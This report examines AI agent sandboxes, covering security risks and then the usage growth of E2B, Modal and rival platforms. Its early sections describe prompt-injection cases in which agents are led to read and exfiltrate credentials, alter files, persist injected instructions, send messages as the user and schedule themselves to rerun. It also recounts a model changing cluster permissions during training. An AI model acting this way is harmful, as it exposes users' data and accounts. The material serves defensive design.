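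Unit 42 found that code in the sandbox could also obtain the role's temporary credentials by requesting them from a service inside the microVM. AWS has since introduced a stricter version of that service, which requires a session token. The requirement protects an agent's main program against some common web attacks, but it makes little difference in the interpreter, because code that can run any command can also request the token. After Unit 42's report, AWS added a warning that the default roles are for development and testing.

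Narrow permissions can't protect sensitive data that the task itself requires. The script has to read the spreadsheet to compare the regions, and read access is enough for an attacker to copy it. The platform could remove the addresses before uploading the file, since the question concerns only regions and sales. That works for a fixed task but is harder for an agent that receives a new request every time.

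### Asking a person, and relying on the model

A platform can ask the user to approve risky actions. Anthropic did this in Claude Code and found that users approved about 93% of the requests. Many of those requests were presumably harmless, so the figure does not measure mistakes, but Anthropic observed that people paid less attention as requests increased. It then added a sandbox that let the agent work within fixed limits without asking, which reduced the requests by 84% and should make it easier for users to consider each one carefully.

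Approval also depends on the user understanding the request and on the system showing one. A developer may understand a shell command, but many of Cowork's users would not. In the ChatGPT case, the system showed no request because it did not classify a DNS lookup as a data transfer.

The user may even deliver the attack. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like ordinary setup work. The prompt included instructions to read the colleague's AWS credentials and send them to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A request for approval would have gone to the colleague who had just pasted the prompt. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would reliably have stopped the attack.

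Training helps models resist hidden instructions. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7, its leading general model in spring 2026, followed the attacker in about 0.1% of single attempts on one benchmark, and in 5% to 6% of cases after the attacker made 100 attempts, adapting them to the model's responses. These results are strong for someone who opens one suspicious file but less reassuring for a platform with millions of sessions, where an attacker can plant the same text in thousands of documents and needs only one to work.

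### Damage to files and accounts

Blocking outgoing traffic does not prevent an attacker from changing data instead of stealing it. When a user attaches a folder to Cowork, scripts in the sandbox work on the original files. Anthropic's *Security and data handling* confirms that Claude's changes go directly to the user's disk. An injected script could delete the sales figures or, less noticeably, change a few of them. A faulty script could do the same by accident.

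Cowork offers three levels of access to a folder: read-only, read and write, and read and write without deletion. The third level stops a script from deleting a file but not from overwriting its contents. Read-only access is safer for the spreadsheet question, with a separate folder for the chart, but it does not suit a user who wants Claude to tidy up the original. Restoring a snapshot of the sandbox would not recover a shared folder, so the user needs a backup that the agent cannot change.

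Changes to a shared folder can also have effects outside the sandbox. If a script alters a program there, the user may later run that program on their own computer with their full permissions. Sometimes code can run as soon as the user opens the folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that let a project folder run an attacker's code before the user had agreed to trust the folder. In one, the attacker only had to include a settings file in the project. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait until the user answers the trust question before it reads such settings.

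Injected text can also persist. Agents increasingly keep notes and instructions in files that they reread at the start of each session. Anthropic warns that the agent would read an attacker's text in one of these files every time it started, even if the platform had deleted the original sandbox.

Connected accounts extend the damage beyond the sandbox. Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* notes that an injected agent can send messages as the user and schedule itself to run again. These actions take place on other companies' servers, where neither Firecracker nor gVisor has control. A platform can reduce the risk by letting the agent draft a message but not send it, or read a database but not change it.

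### How the sandbox still limits the damage

The sandbox is still useful. BeyondTrust and Check Point Research could both run commands of their choice inside a sandbox, but neither reported reaching the host or another customer's data. BeyondTrust praised AWS for using full virtual machines and said some competing services did not. However, a prompt injection lets an outsider run code inside the sandbox and try to exploit the software flaws described earlier.

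The sandbox also limits what injected code can find. Claude Code could reach the colleague's AWS credentials because it was running on the colleague's own computer. A script in Cowork's virtual machine would not have found them, since it can access only the files and folders the user has attached and a few supporting files. When Cowork runs on Anthropic's servers, each session gets a separate environment that Anthropic deletes at the end, so the next user's script can't find anything from the earlier session.

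How much data an attacker can take therefore depends largely on what the user or operator has made available. In PromptArmor's demonstration, that data was one folder of property documents. In Rehberger's, it included past conversations, because Claude could search them. An AgentCore interpreter with the default role could access every storage bucket and secret in the customer's AWS account, even though it ran in a Firecracker microVM.

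## E2B: from 40,000 sandboxes a month to billions in total

Few teams that build agents want to run their own microVMs, firewalls and credential proxies. E2B rents them ready-made sandboxes by the second. The published counts of sandboxes started have grown very fast, but they come from E2B and its investors, and some are hard to reconcile.

### From DevBook to E2B

Vasek Mlejnsky and Tomas Valenta founded E2B in 2023. They had spent the preceding years working on DevBook, a tool that let programmers try out a product in the browser while reading its documentation. DevBook already had sandboxes because it had to run visitors' code.

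Mlejnsky, the chief executive, described how E2B began in *Why Every Agent needs Open Source Cloud Sandboxes*, an April 2025 episode of Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers. In March 2023 the two founders were burned out and took about two weeks off to experiment with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They gave an agent the DevBook sandbox as a tool, and the agent fetched a code repository, wrote a program, started a server, tested the result and put it online. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, reshared their demonstration, and about half a million people saw it within days. The founders soon dropped the agent and kept the sandbox. The name E2B is short for "English to bits".

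They then needed about half a year to find something customers would use. Their first plan was to host whole agents, which attracted people who wanted finished apps that the models of 2023 could not yet build. Advertising a "cloud computer for AI" also failed, because developers did not know what to do with one. E2B had more success with code interpreting for data analysis, which developers already knew from ChatGPT.

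For this, E2B ran the code in a notebook environment, which keeps variables in memory between snippets of code. Early models often wrote a short snippet that referred to a variable from the previous one. If each snippet had run as a new program, the code would have failed because the variable no longer existed.

### From template to running sandbox

A customer's sandboxes start from a template, which the customer can build on any Debian-based Linux distribution with the packages and tools the agent will need. E2B starts each sandbox from a snapshot, in its own Firecracker microVM. The application controls the sandbox through an API that can run shell commands, read and write files, or open a graphical desktop.

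VentureBeat reported in July 2025 that a new sandbox takes about 150 ms to start. Restoring a Firecracker snapshot can take only a few milliseconds, so much of that time probably goes into choosing a server and connecting the network.

E2B has described a setup in which many microVMs can share one read-only copy of the root file system, according to its profile on the website of AI Engineer, a developer conference. OverlayFS, a Linux feature that stacks one file system on another, keeps each sandbox's changes in a separate writable layer. This saves a lot of storage because each sandbox does not need a full disk, but it could also create the conditions for the page-cache timing attack by Abudraham and colleagues.

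E2B says its default sandbox now has two virtual processors and 4 GiB of memory. In April 2025 the free tier had half a gigabyte, though Mlejnsky said some customers already used 64 GB.

When an agent has to wait, the application can pause the sandbox and resume it later with memory and disk intact. At the time of the podcast, a sandbox could run for up to 24 hours and stay paused for up to 30 days.

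Each sandbox has its own kernel, but they all depend on the same control plane, the software that receives requests and decides where sandboxes run. The control plane failed on June 24, 2026 (E2B, 2026). Three weeks earlier, engineers had changed a database password directly on the live system without updating the stored configuration. A routine update then restored the old connection details. All the API servers restarted at once, none could reach the database, and no customer could start a sandbox for 29 minutes. At that summer's average rate, roughly 130,000 to 170,000 sandboxes would have started in that time. E2B found no sign of lost data or unauthorized access. It promised to introduce such changes gradually, with a health check at each step.

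### What customers run

In 2024 most customers wanted data analysis like the spreadsheet example. Perplexity, an AI search engine, used E2B to draw charts for its paying users and took one week to add the feature, according to VentureBeat. These jobs are short, and the sandbox can disappear once the chart is ready.

Mlejnsky says the next change came at the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, when models became able to use more of the machine. E2B's public code had included a sandbox with a graphical desktop for six months before any model could operate it. E2B launched the desktop as a product in October 2024, when Anthropic released a model that could click and type. Mlejnsky still called desktop use experimental in April 2025. Agents that worked through files and a command line spread faster.

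Manus, a general-purpose agent from early 2025, is the best-documented case. Tizkova explains in *How Manus Uses E2B to Provide Agents With Virtual Computers* that one agent splits the user's request into subtasks and other agents carry them out with 27 tools, including a web browser, a terminal and a file system. A task can take dozens of minutes, and all its steps happen in one sandbox, so a file the agent downloads at the start is still there when the agent writes a report. Manus pauses the sandbox when the agent needs a decision or a password from the user, or has to pass a CAPTCHA. Paying users can keep their data in the sandbox for up to 14 days.

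According to Tizkova, who works for E2B, Manus first tried Docker but gave it up because containers took 10 to 20 seconds to start and lacked the full functions of an operating system, which the agent needed to install apps and Python packages. But a container usually starts in about a second, so most of the delay probably came from what Manus loaded or set up around it. Programs in a container can also install Python packages. The stronger reason for Manus to use microVMs is that its agents run untrusted code for many different users.

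Researchers use E2B to evaluate models. LMArena, now called Arena, is a leaderboard that began at the University of California, Berkeley. It asks people to compare apps written by different models, and runs those apps in E2B's sandboxes. It had started more than 230,000 sandboxes by July 2025. According to a case study E2B published in October 2026, Arena was starting 600,000 a day. One of E2B's investors helped it win this customer by making the introduction and writing the code that connected the two services.

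Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, began using E2B to train models. In its Open R1 project, an attempt to reproduce the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, a model receives a programming problem and writes a solution. A sandbox runs the solution, and a reward function returns one if it works and zero if it does not. The training program uses this reward to adjust the model. According to Mlejnsky, each training step uses hundreds or thousands of sandboxes at once. The sandboxes run on ordinary processors, so the tests do not take up time on the expensive graphics processors.

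Hugging Face also had a practical reason to keep the code away from its own machines. Mlejnsky said that a model had once changed the permissions on the cluster where its code ran, and a developer lost access. The team had to take down the cluster and set it up again. If the code had run in a sandbox, they could have deleted the sandbox and started a new one.

Download counts support this account of a shift in use. Developers control E2B through Python and JavaScript packages. Mlejnsky said that data analysis mostly attracts Python programmers, while app builders prefer JavaScript. In April 2025 he estimated about 500,000 downloads a month for Python and 250,000 for JavaScript. By mid-2026 JavaScript had overtaken Python. E2B's *Built in the open* lists 8.4 million JavaScript downloads in 30 days and 5.6 million for Python.

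### Where the 40,000 and the 15 million come from

The two numbers behind E2B's best-known growth figure come from one exchange on Latent Space. Co-host Alessio Fanelli, citing E2B's investor updates, gave 40,000 sandboxes for March 2024 and asked how many there had been in March 2025. Mlejnsky answered, "15 million around that."

Both hosts said at the start that they were investors in E2B. Fanelli is a partner at Decibel, the venture capital firm that led E2B's $11.5 million funding round in October 2024. Decibel also took part in the $21 million round of July 28, 2025, which Insight Partners' *E2B Raises a $21M Series A to Offer Cloud for AI Agents* (2025) announced. An investor therefore read the first number aloud from a company report, and the chief executive gave the second as a rounded answer in conversation.

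Fanelli almost certainly repeated the 15 million figure in his next sentence, but the podcast's machine-made transcript garbles E2B's growth over the year as "from 40,000 to 50,000", which would be an increase of only 25%. Machine-written summaries have since given the figure as 50 million, more than three times too high.

The company timeline in E2B's *The open-source, secure environment* gives 40,000 sandboxes for March 2024 and shows monthly volume passing 15 million in 2025. It rules out the 50,000 in the transcript but is not independent confirmation, because it also comes from E2B.

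### What growth of 375 times means

Going from 40,000 to 15 million is an increase of 375 times. If the growth had been steady over the twelve months, the number would have multiplied each month by

*g* = 375^(1/12) ≈ 1.64,

which is growth of about 64% a month. The doubling time is

ln 2 / ln 1.64 ≈ 1.4 months,

or about six weeks.

E2B could grow this fast only because its base was very small. In March 2024, it started 40,000 sandboxes, or one about every 65 seconds. Arena alone, at its 2026 rate, would start that many in about an hour and a half. With so few sandboxes at the beginning, one new customer could change the growth multiple considerably. E2B also could not keep growing at 64% a month. Another year at that rate would have taken it to 5.6 billion starts in March 2026 alone, more than it has reported for its entire history.

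The 15 million is easier to picture as a rate. Over a 30-day month it averages about 5.8 starts a second. Little's law, used earlier to size Lambda's pool of microVMs, turns this into an average number of sandboxes running at the same time. If each one ran for five minutes, the average was

*L* = 5.8 × 300 = 1,740.

The five minutes are an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. Mlejnsky said that jobs on E2B lasted from five seconds to five hours. An average of about 29 sandboxes would have been running at once if every job had taken five seconds, and about 104,000 if every job had taken five hours.

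An average also doesn't show the peaks, which determine how many servers E2B needs. In July 2025, E2B's *We Raised $21M to Give Fortune 100 Cloud for AI Agents* reported that Hugging Face and LMArena ran tens of thousands of machines at once. A single customer's peak could therefore be several times the estimated average for all of E2B four months earlier. The same is true of Rogo, which makes AI tools for banks and investors and runs 10,000 to 15,000 sandboxes at once, according to its June 2026 case study.

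### Do the other totals fit?

Decibel's *E2B*, an undated interview with Mlejnsky on the investor's website, gives two more monthly figures, 20,000 sandboxes in April and 2 million in September. The interview must date from 2025, because it refers to the October 2024 desktop product as from "last year". The September figure is almost certainly from 2024, since E2B was already far above 2 million by March 2025.

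The April 2024 figure of 20,000 sandboxes is half the 40,000 that E2B gives for March. Usage may have dropped, as it easily can when a service has few customers. E2B may also have counted differently, since Mlejnsky speaks in the interview of sandboxes created "for our customers", which might exclude the company's own tests. Or one of the figures may be wrong. Growth from 20,000 in April 2024 to 15 million in March 2025 would be a 750-fold increase in eleven months, or about 83% a month. That is double the headline multiple, but either way E2B grew extremely fast from almost nothing.

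The September figure shows that growth was uneven. Steady growth of 64% a month would have given about 775,000 sandboxes in September 2024, well short of the reported 2 million. The number grew by about 92% a month from March to September, and by about 40% a month from September to the following March. Mlejnsky was right in absolute terms to describe 2025 as the year growth took off, because E2B added about 2 million monthly starts in the first six months and 13 million in the next six. But percentage growth was already slowing when he said this.

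In July 2025, E2B reported "hundreds of millions of sandbox sessions" since the previous October. The claim is plausible if "hundreds of millions" means about 200 million. Growth of 40% a month would have produced about 46 million sessions from October through March and, if it continued, about 149 million from April through July, for a total of 195 million. A total of 400 or 500 million would have required much faster growth in the spring of 2025.

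After that, growth must have slowed sharply. At 40% a month, E2B would have reached one billion starts in December 2025, but it didn't reach that total until June 3, 2026. It reached two billion in October, and by late November it reported more than three billion.

These totals give approximate monthly rates. E2B says only that it reached its second billion in October, so the lower figure for the summer of 2026 is based on an assumed date of October 31, and the higher figure on October 1.

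| Period | Reported figure | Starts per month |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 40,000 in the month | 40,000 |
| April 2024 (probable year) | 20,000 in the month | 20,000 |
| September 2024 (probable year) | 2 million in the month | 2 million |
| March 2025 | About 15 million in the month | 15 million |
| October 2024 to July 2025 | "Hundreds of millions" in total | At least 20 million on average |
| August 2025 to June 3, 2026 | The rest of the first billion | At most 77 million on average |
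| June 3 to October 2026 | The second billion | 200 to 250 million on average |
| October to late November 2026 | The third billion | At least 500 million on average |

The third billion sandboxes took at most about 60 days, compared with 120 to 150 for the second. E2B's rate therefore at least doubled in the autumn of 2026, to more than 30 times its March 2025 level. As the company had predicted on November 5, it reached three billion within 30 days.

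The cause of this jump is not clear from the published totals. More agents may have been running, or a few large customers may have started training models. If 600,000 sandboxes a day was Arena's usual rate, it would have accounted for 7% to 9% of E2B's second billion. A few customers of that size could account for much of the total.

### What a start does not measure

A start is the creation of one sandbox, so the number of starts is not a count of users or tasks. A Manus user may need one sandbox for an hour's work, while one training run can start thousands with no user involved. An agent that tries several approaches in copies of its sandbox may produce a dozen starts for a single question, and retries after a failure may add more.

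E2B defines its total as "cumulative starts across all regions". This leaves open whether resuming a paused sandbox counts as a start. If it does, agents that pause whenever they wait for a user could add many starts to the total.

It is also unclear whether the total includes sandboxes that customers run on their own servers. E2B's software is open source, and anyone can install it without a contract. Tizkova writes that Manus runs E2B on its own machines, but according to E2B's press release of November 2026, Manus signed up through the self-service platform and grew from there. Manus may have used both at different times. If the total covers only E2B's own cloud, it leaves out self-hosted use, possibly including that of a very large customer.

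The count of starts also leaves out how long sandboxes run, so it understates the growth in total running time. Latent Space reported that the average sandbox ran more than ten times as long in 2025 as in 2024, mostly because of long-running agents such as Manus. If sandboxes ran for 30 seconds in March 2024 and five minutes in March 2025, total running time rose by a factor of 3,750, and an average of fewer than one sandbox was running at any moment in March 2024. This is only a rough illustration, because the tenfold increase applies to whole years.

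The number of sandboxes started also leaves out storage. In April 2025, E2B did not charge for storage, and Mlejnsky said that one customer had produced a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data. That customer could be expensive to serve even if it started few sandboxes.

### Accounts, teams and revenue

E2B often says that 94 of the Fortune 100, the hundred largest American companies by revenue, have signed up. It counts any company "with at least one E2B account", so a bank would count even if a single engineer had opened a free account, run one script and never returned.

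E2B has not always kept this distinction clear. In its July 2025 announcement, it said that 88% of the Fortune 100 had signed up, then described the product as "used by the vast majority" of them. The percentage is evidence that E2B is well known among developers at these companies, though VentureBeat presented it as evidence of rapid adoption by large companies. According to its timeline, E2B did not sign its first contract worth more than $1 million a year until 2025, so many of these accounts probably brought in little money at the time.

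E2B defines its count of teams somewhat more strictly, reporting that more than 100,000 have run at least one sandbox. The press release of November 5, 2026, gives a figure of close to 200,000 teams that "use" the service. The larger number may be newer, or may include teams that signed up but never started a sandbox.

That press release also contains E2B's first public revenue figure. The copy in Simplify's *E2B*, a company profile on a job site, gives annual recurring revenue of more than $100 million, up from $8 million a year earlier. This measure converts current sales into a yearly amount, so E2B had not necessarily received $100 million. One newspaper's headline for the same release gives $120 million. The release also forecasts more than $150 million in "net new revenue" for 2026. If this means recurring revenue, E2B would have had to add tens of millions of dollars in the last eight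 weeks of the year to meet the forecast.

E2B's revenue provides a rough check on the number of starts. At the E2B rates listed in an August 2026 price comparison by CreateOS, a competitor (also reproduced on Simplify), a default sandbox costs about 17 cents an hour. During the second billion starts, E2B was starting sandboxes at a rate of 2.4 to 3 billion a year. At that rate, revenue of $100 million comes to 3 or 4 cents per start, which pays for 12 to 15 minutes. At the faster rate of the third billion, it comes to less than 2 cents per start, which pays for at most about six minutes.

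Running times of a few minutes are plausible for a mix of short scripts and long agent sessions, so the revenue is consistent with the number of sandbox starts. The estimate ignores monthly fees, discounts and larger machines, and both figures come from E2B.

### Who has checked the figures

No outside audit of E2B's usage figures appears to have been published. E2B's *Run agents your security team can sign off on* advertises a SOC 2 Type II report, for which an outside auditor examines a company's controls, such as those on access to customers' data, over a period of months. Such a report does not confirm how many sandboxes a company has started. E2B's open-source code shows how it isolates a sandbox, but not how often the company's servers run that code.

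Outsiders can check the downloads because the public registries for the Python and JavaScript packages keep their own counts. Together, the packages had about 14 million downloads a month in mid-2026, nearly 19 times Mlejnsky's estimate from April 2025. E2B's monthly sandbox starts rose by a factor of 13 to 17 over roughly the same period, according to its totals. The similarity supports E2B's account of its growth only weakly, because automated systems download a package again each time they rebuild a program, and one download can lead to a single start or to millions.

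## What other platforms use and what they report

E2B runs every sandbox in a Firecracker microVM. Some of its competitors use gVisor, and others let customers choose. Several publish usage figures, though few count sandbox starts as E2B does.

### Which isolation each platform uses

Modal, a cloud company best known for renting out graphics processors, runs sandboxes in gVisor by default. Developers can use an experimental setting to run a full virtual machine instead, according to Modal's *VM Sandboxes*. MinIO's *Modal VM Sandbox*, a guide to storage software that needs the virtual machine option, reports that Modal labels the option a beta.

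Google also supports gVisor in GKE Agent Sandbox, the part of its Kubernetes service meant for agents, which became generally available in May 2026. Royal and Hockin (2026), in *Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available for everyone*, write that gVisor support is built in and that operators can plug in alternatives such as Kata Containers, open-source software that runs containers inside microVMs. Google's own microVM option combines Kata with Cloud Hypervisor rather than Firecracker.

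Each code interpreter session in AWS's Bedrock AgentCore runs in its own microVM, according to AWS's *Session management*. A session lasts 15 minutes by default and 8 hours at most, after which AWS shuts down the microVM and clears its memory. AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents* describes the same arrangement for the service that hosts the agents, so an agent that uses both services runs in one microVM and its generated code runs in another. AWS doesn't name the virtual machine monitor in either description, but it says its newer Lambda MicroVMs use Firecracker.

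Vercel also says its sandboxes use Firecracker. Narvas (2026) announced their general release on the company's user forum on February 2, in *Vercel Sandboxes are now generally available*. Blaxel, a startup that hosts agents and their sandboxes, uses its own modified version of Firecracker. Docker sells a product that puts each coding agent in a microVM on the developer's own computer.

Daytona offers both containers and virtual machines, according to its *Isolation* page, though outside descriptions disagree about which it uses. The containers rely on namespaces and resource limits. Only the virtual machines, which run Linux or Windows, have their own kernels and a hardware boundary. Daytona says that code can run as root in a container "without affecting the runner", meaning the host. That holds only while the host kernel has no flaw like Copy Fail, which Daytona found to be exploitable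 on its shared servers.

The cloud platform Northflank mainly uses Kata with Cloud Hypervisor, and uses Firecracker or gVisor where they suit the job, according to the company's own article, *Northflank vs Modal Sandboxes* (Emeni, 2026). According to InfoQ (2026), Cloudflare runs full sandboxes in containers and lighter jobs in V8 isolates, which are separate JavaScript environments within one process, a design that AWS rejected for Lambda.

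The model companies also use both kinds of isolation. Anthropic runs code from the Claude app in gVisor and uses a full virtual machine for Cowork. OpenAI describes the container behind its Code Interpreter as a virtual machine.

### Start time

Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* compares the two options Google sells. A gVisor sandbox starts in less than 200 ms and a microVM in about one to two seconds. These figures are close to the cold-start times that Segarra and colleagues measured.

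Blaxel, by contrast, reports that starts became faster after it moved from containers to microVMs. In early 2025 its containers took 2 to 10 seconds to start, while the microVMs that replaced them took less than 25 ms. The containers emulated most Linux system calls, as gVisor does, though Blaxel does not name the software.

The choice of isolation can't explain such a large difference by itself. Firecracker's boot target is five times as long as Blaxel's start time, so Blaxel is almost certainly resuming microVMs that it prepared earlier. Lambda MicroVMs also start from a snapshot, according to AWS. Google keeps a pool of gVisor sandboxes prepared in advance, and Royal and Hockin report that 90% of requests to the pool receive one within 200 ms. Differences in advertised start times therefore mostly reflect how much work each platform did beforehand.

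When a platform starts many sandboxes at once, other delays matter more. In *Scaling to 1 million concurrent sandboxes in seconds*, Weld and Adams describe how Modal rebuilt the software that assigns sandboxes to servers. The old version had to record each sandbox in a central database before the sandbox could start. In the new version, scheduling servers choose a machine using data in their own memory and contact it directly. This assigned sandboxes so quickly that many containers reached the same machine at once and competed for a lock in the host kernel's networking code. Some took tens of seconds to start, and Modal had to change how it sets up networking. Anjali and Swift had measured the same kind of contention in the laboratory.

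### Graphics processors and compatibility

gVisor's clearest practical advantage is that it supports graphics processors (GPUs). Both Google and Modal support GPUs in gVisor, but Google's microVMs and Modal's virtual machines cannot use them. Modal's customers use gVisor sandboxes with GPUs for machine-learning experiments and video processing, according to *Behind the scenes of Modal sandboxes* (Catanzaro, 2026).

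Protection is weaker for sandboxes that use graphics processors. Google Cloud warns that gVisor does not block every attack on NVIDIA's driver. It also tells customers not to let sandboxes take turns on one graphics processor, because the sandboxes would not be fully isolated from each other. Daytona gives each graphics sandbox exclusive use of its processor, but the sandbox is a container.

Virtual machines have better compatibility than gVisor. Modal gives the example of a script that formats an ordinary file as a disk and mounts it. The script works in a virtual machine but fails in gVisor. Modal recommends virtual machines for agents that run Docker inside their sandbox, and says virtual machines also access the main file system faster for most workloads. When Modal introduced the virtual machine option, its *Product updates* also listed systemd among the features that required it. gVisor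 has supported systemd since September 2026, so the compatibility gap is narrowing.

Google recommends microVMs for programs that expect a full Linux kernel or make many small reads and writes. This agrees with the file tests by Young and colleagues.

### Nested virtualization and cost

Google offers gVisor on most of its machine types, but microVMs only on those that support nested virtualization. This restriction probably matters even more to Modal, which draws on spare capacity from more than 20 cloud providers and could not use some of it if every sandbox needed KVM. Modal does not give this as a reason for choosing gVisor, but gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* advertises that the sandbox does not require KVM and can return idle memory to the host.

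Memory is a large part of the overhead. Google's microVMs each reserve a quarter of a processor and 130 MiB of memory on top of what the program needs. A thousand of them would reserve 250 processors and about 127 GiB before running any code. gVisor's overhead is smaller when idle and varies with the workload. Modal's virtual machines also have a fixed amount of memory, 1 GiB unless the customer asks for more, though they can use extra processor time when it is available.

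Catanzaro, whose firm Amplify Partners has invested in Modal, argues that a full virtual machine for every sandbox would add huge overhead, whereas hundreds of gVisor sandboxes fit in one virtual machine. The argument is much weaker against Firecracker than against conventional virtual machines, since AWS runs up to thousands of microVMs on one Lambda server. Google's 130 MiB figure is also specific to Kata with Cloud Hypervisor and does not apply to every microVM.

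### One weekend, three counts

Lovable, a service that builds apps from written descriptions, ran its sandboxes on Modal during a promotional weekend. Modal reports that users built an estimated 250,000 apps in 48 hours, and that Modal ran more than a million sandboxes for the event, with up to 20,000 running at once.

The figures are consistent with one another. A million starts in 48 hours is about 5.8 a second, or four for each app. The average number running cannot exceed the peak, so by Little's law the average running time was

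*W* = *L*/*λ* ≤ 20,000 / 5.8 ≈ 3,450 seconds,

which means that the average sandbox ran for less than an hour. Without both the rate and the number running at once, nobody could work this out.

The differences between units are even larger in training. Catanzaro explains that the number of executions in reinforcement learning is the number of tasks multiplied by the attempts at each task and the steps in each attempt. For example, a training run with 1,000 tasks, 16 attempts at each task and 30 steps per attempt would execute 480,000 steps. If every attempt had its own sandbox, the run would use 16,000 sandboxes, so a platform that counted steps would report 30 times as much activity as one that counted sandboxes.

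Blaxel's best-known figure counts requests rather than sandboxes. At the end of 2025, the company was serving more than 7.5 million requests a day, or 225 million in a 30-day month. That total is similar to E2B's monthly starts in the summer of 2026, but one sandbox can receive many requests. Blaxel writes that an agent can make dozens or even hundreds of tool calls. At 100 requests per sandbox, 7.5 million requests would need 75,000 sandboxes a day, or about 2.25 million a month. Some requests may not involve a sandbox, because Blaxel also hosts agents and the servers that connect them to outside tools.

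Vercel's figure of 2.7 million a day counts deployments, in which a customer publishes a new version of a website or app. Vercel starts a microVM for each one. Vercel Sandbox runs on the same underlying system, but the figure does not include its use. Similarly, AWS's count of Lambda invocations does not measure the use of Lambda MicroVMs.

### The published figures

A blank figure means the documents cited here give no usage count for that service. The table includes E2B's latest total for comparison.

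| Platform | Isolation | Figure | Unit | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modal | gVisor; virtual machine optional | Over 1 billion | Sandboxes started, cumulative | To May 21, 2026 | Modal (2026) |
| Modal | gVisor; virtual machine optional | Close to 3 billion | Sandboxes started, cumulative | 2023 to October 14, 2026 | Stanciuc (2026), in *Modal raises $750M at $15.75bn valuation as run rate tops $1bn* |
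| Modal | gVisor; virtual machine optional | "Millions" | Sandboxes run per day | 2026 | Weld and Adams |
| Modal, one AI lab | gVisor; virtual machine optional | About 100,000 | Concurrent sandboxes | April 2026 | Catanzaro |
| Modal, Lovable's weekend | gVisor; virtual machine optional | Up to 20,000 | Concurrent sandboxes at peak | 48 hours, undated | Modal |
| GKE Agent Sandbox | gVisor; Kata optional | More than 16 times | Growth in sandboxes, no starting number | Under five months, to May 2026 | Royal and Hockin |
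| Bedrock AgentCore | MicroVM | | | | |
| Lambda MicroVMs | Firecracker | | | | |
| Vercel Sandbox | Firecracker | | | | |
| Vercel's build system | Firecracker | Over 2.7 million | Deployments per day | Early 2026 | Vercel |
| Daytona | Container or virtual machine | | | | |
| Blaxel | Modified Firecracker | Over 7.5 million | Requests per day | End of 2025 | Blaxel |
| E2B | Firecracker | More than 3 billion | Sandbox starts, cumulative | To late November 2026 | E2B |

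The table leaves out capacity figures. Google's system can allocate 300 sandboxes a second in each cluster, or about 778 million a month if one cluster did so without pause. Modal has run a million sandboxes at once in a test, creating them all in under a minute. Its ordinary limits are 250 concurrent sandboxes on the cheapest plan and 10,000 on the next, according to Modal.

Catanzaro wrote in April 2026 that a major AI lab was running on the order of 100,000 sandboxes at once on Modal and wanted to reach a million. But Weld and Adams, writing after Modal had rebuilt its system, said that Modal supported at most 50,000 per customer at the time. The lab may have had a special arrangement or several accounts, or Catanzaro may have rounded up generously.

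### How fast the industry is growing

Based on its two announced totals, Modal started at most about 2 billion sandboxes in the 146 days between the announcements, or 13.7 million a day and roughly 410 million a month. Its first billion took from 2023 until some time before May 21, 2026.

In May, sandboxes brought in more than a third of Modal's annualized revenue, which had just passed $300 million, so their annualized revenue was at least $100 million. Stanciuc reports that sandbox revenue had reached $300 million a year by October. Bernhardsson (2026) writes in *Modal crosses $1B in Annualized Run Rate and raises $750M Series D* that usage of all the company's products tripled over the same five months.

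Google's increase of more than 16 times in under five months is even faster, at least 74% a month. But without a starting number, the increase could be from 1,000 sandboxes to 16,000 or from a million to 16 million. It also covers the first months after a preview release, when almost any successful product grows quickly from a small base.

These figures and E2B's rate, which at least doubled in the autumn of 2026, are good evidence that demand for sandboxes rose steeply during the year. Three platforms with different technology and owners report the increase, and two also report the revenue. Much of the increase may come from a few AI labs, since a single lab can run 100,000 sandboxes at once.

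The figures can't be used to calculate an industry-wide growth rate, because each company chose what to publish and when. Modal released both of its totals while announcing new investment, and Blaxel released its figure in a year-end review. A company whose usage was falling would have little reason to announce it. Customers also move between platforms. Lovable came to Modal from another provider, and in May 2026 Google also named Lovable as a customer. Such a move adds to one platform's count without necessarily increasing the industry total.

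### Market shares and the choice of isolation

Market shares can't be calculated because only Modal and E2B publish comparable counts. Which of the two is larger depends on the period and the measure. Between late spring and October 2026, Modal started up to 410 million sandboxes a month and E2B started 200 to 250 million. E2B then rose to at least 500 million a month, but Modal has given no figure for those weeks. Modal's sandboxes earned up to three times as much as all of E2B, partly because Modal also rents sandboxes with graphics processors, which cost more.

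Both counts omit much of the market, including the Docker microVMs that developers run on their own laptops, the gVisor sandboxes that Tencent runs itself, the E2B software that some companies install on their own servers, and the code that Anthropic and OpenAI run for users inside their own products.

Comparing Modal with E2B is not a reliable way to compare gVisor with Firecracker. Modal's total does not separate gVisor sandboxes from virtual machines, and Google's growth figure does not separate gVisor from Kata. Customers also choose platforms for reasons other than isolation, such as price, access to GPUs, or servers in a particular region. Modal's new scheduling system, which made the test with a million sandboxes possible, could in principle work with microVMs too.

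The companies' own decisions are also mixed. Blaxel replaced containers with Firecracker, while Modal added virtual machines but kept gVisor as the default. Google and Northflank sell both. A platform that offers gVisor and microVMs at similar prices could provide more useful evidence by publishing how many sandboxes customers start with each, separately for jobs that do and don't need a graphics processor.
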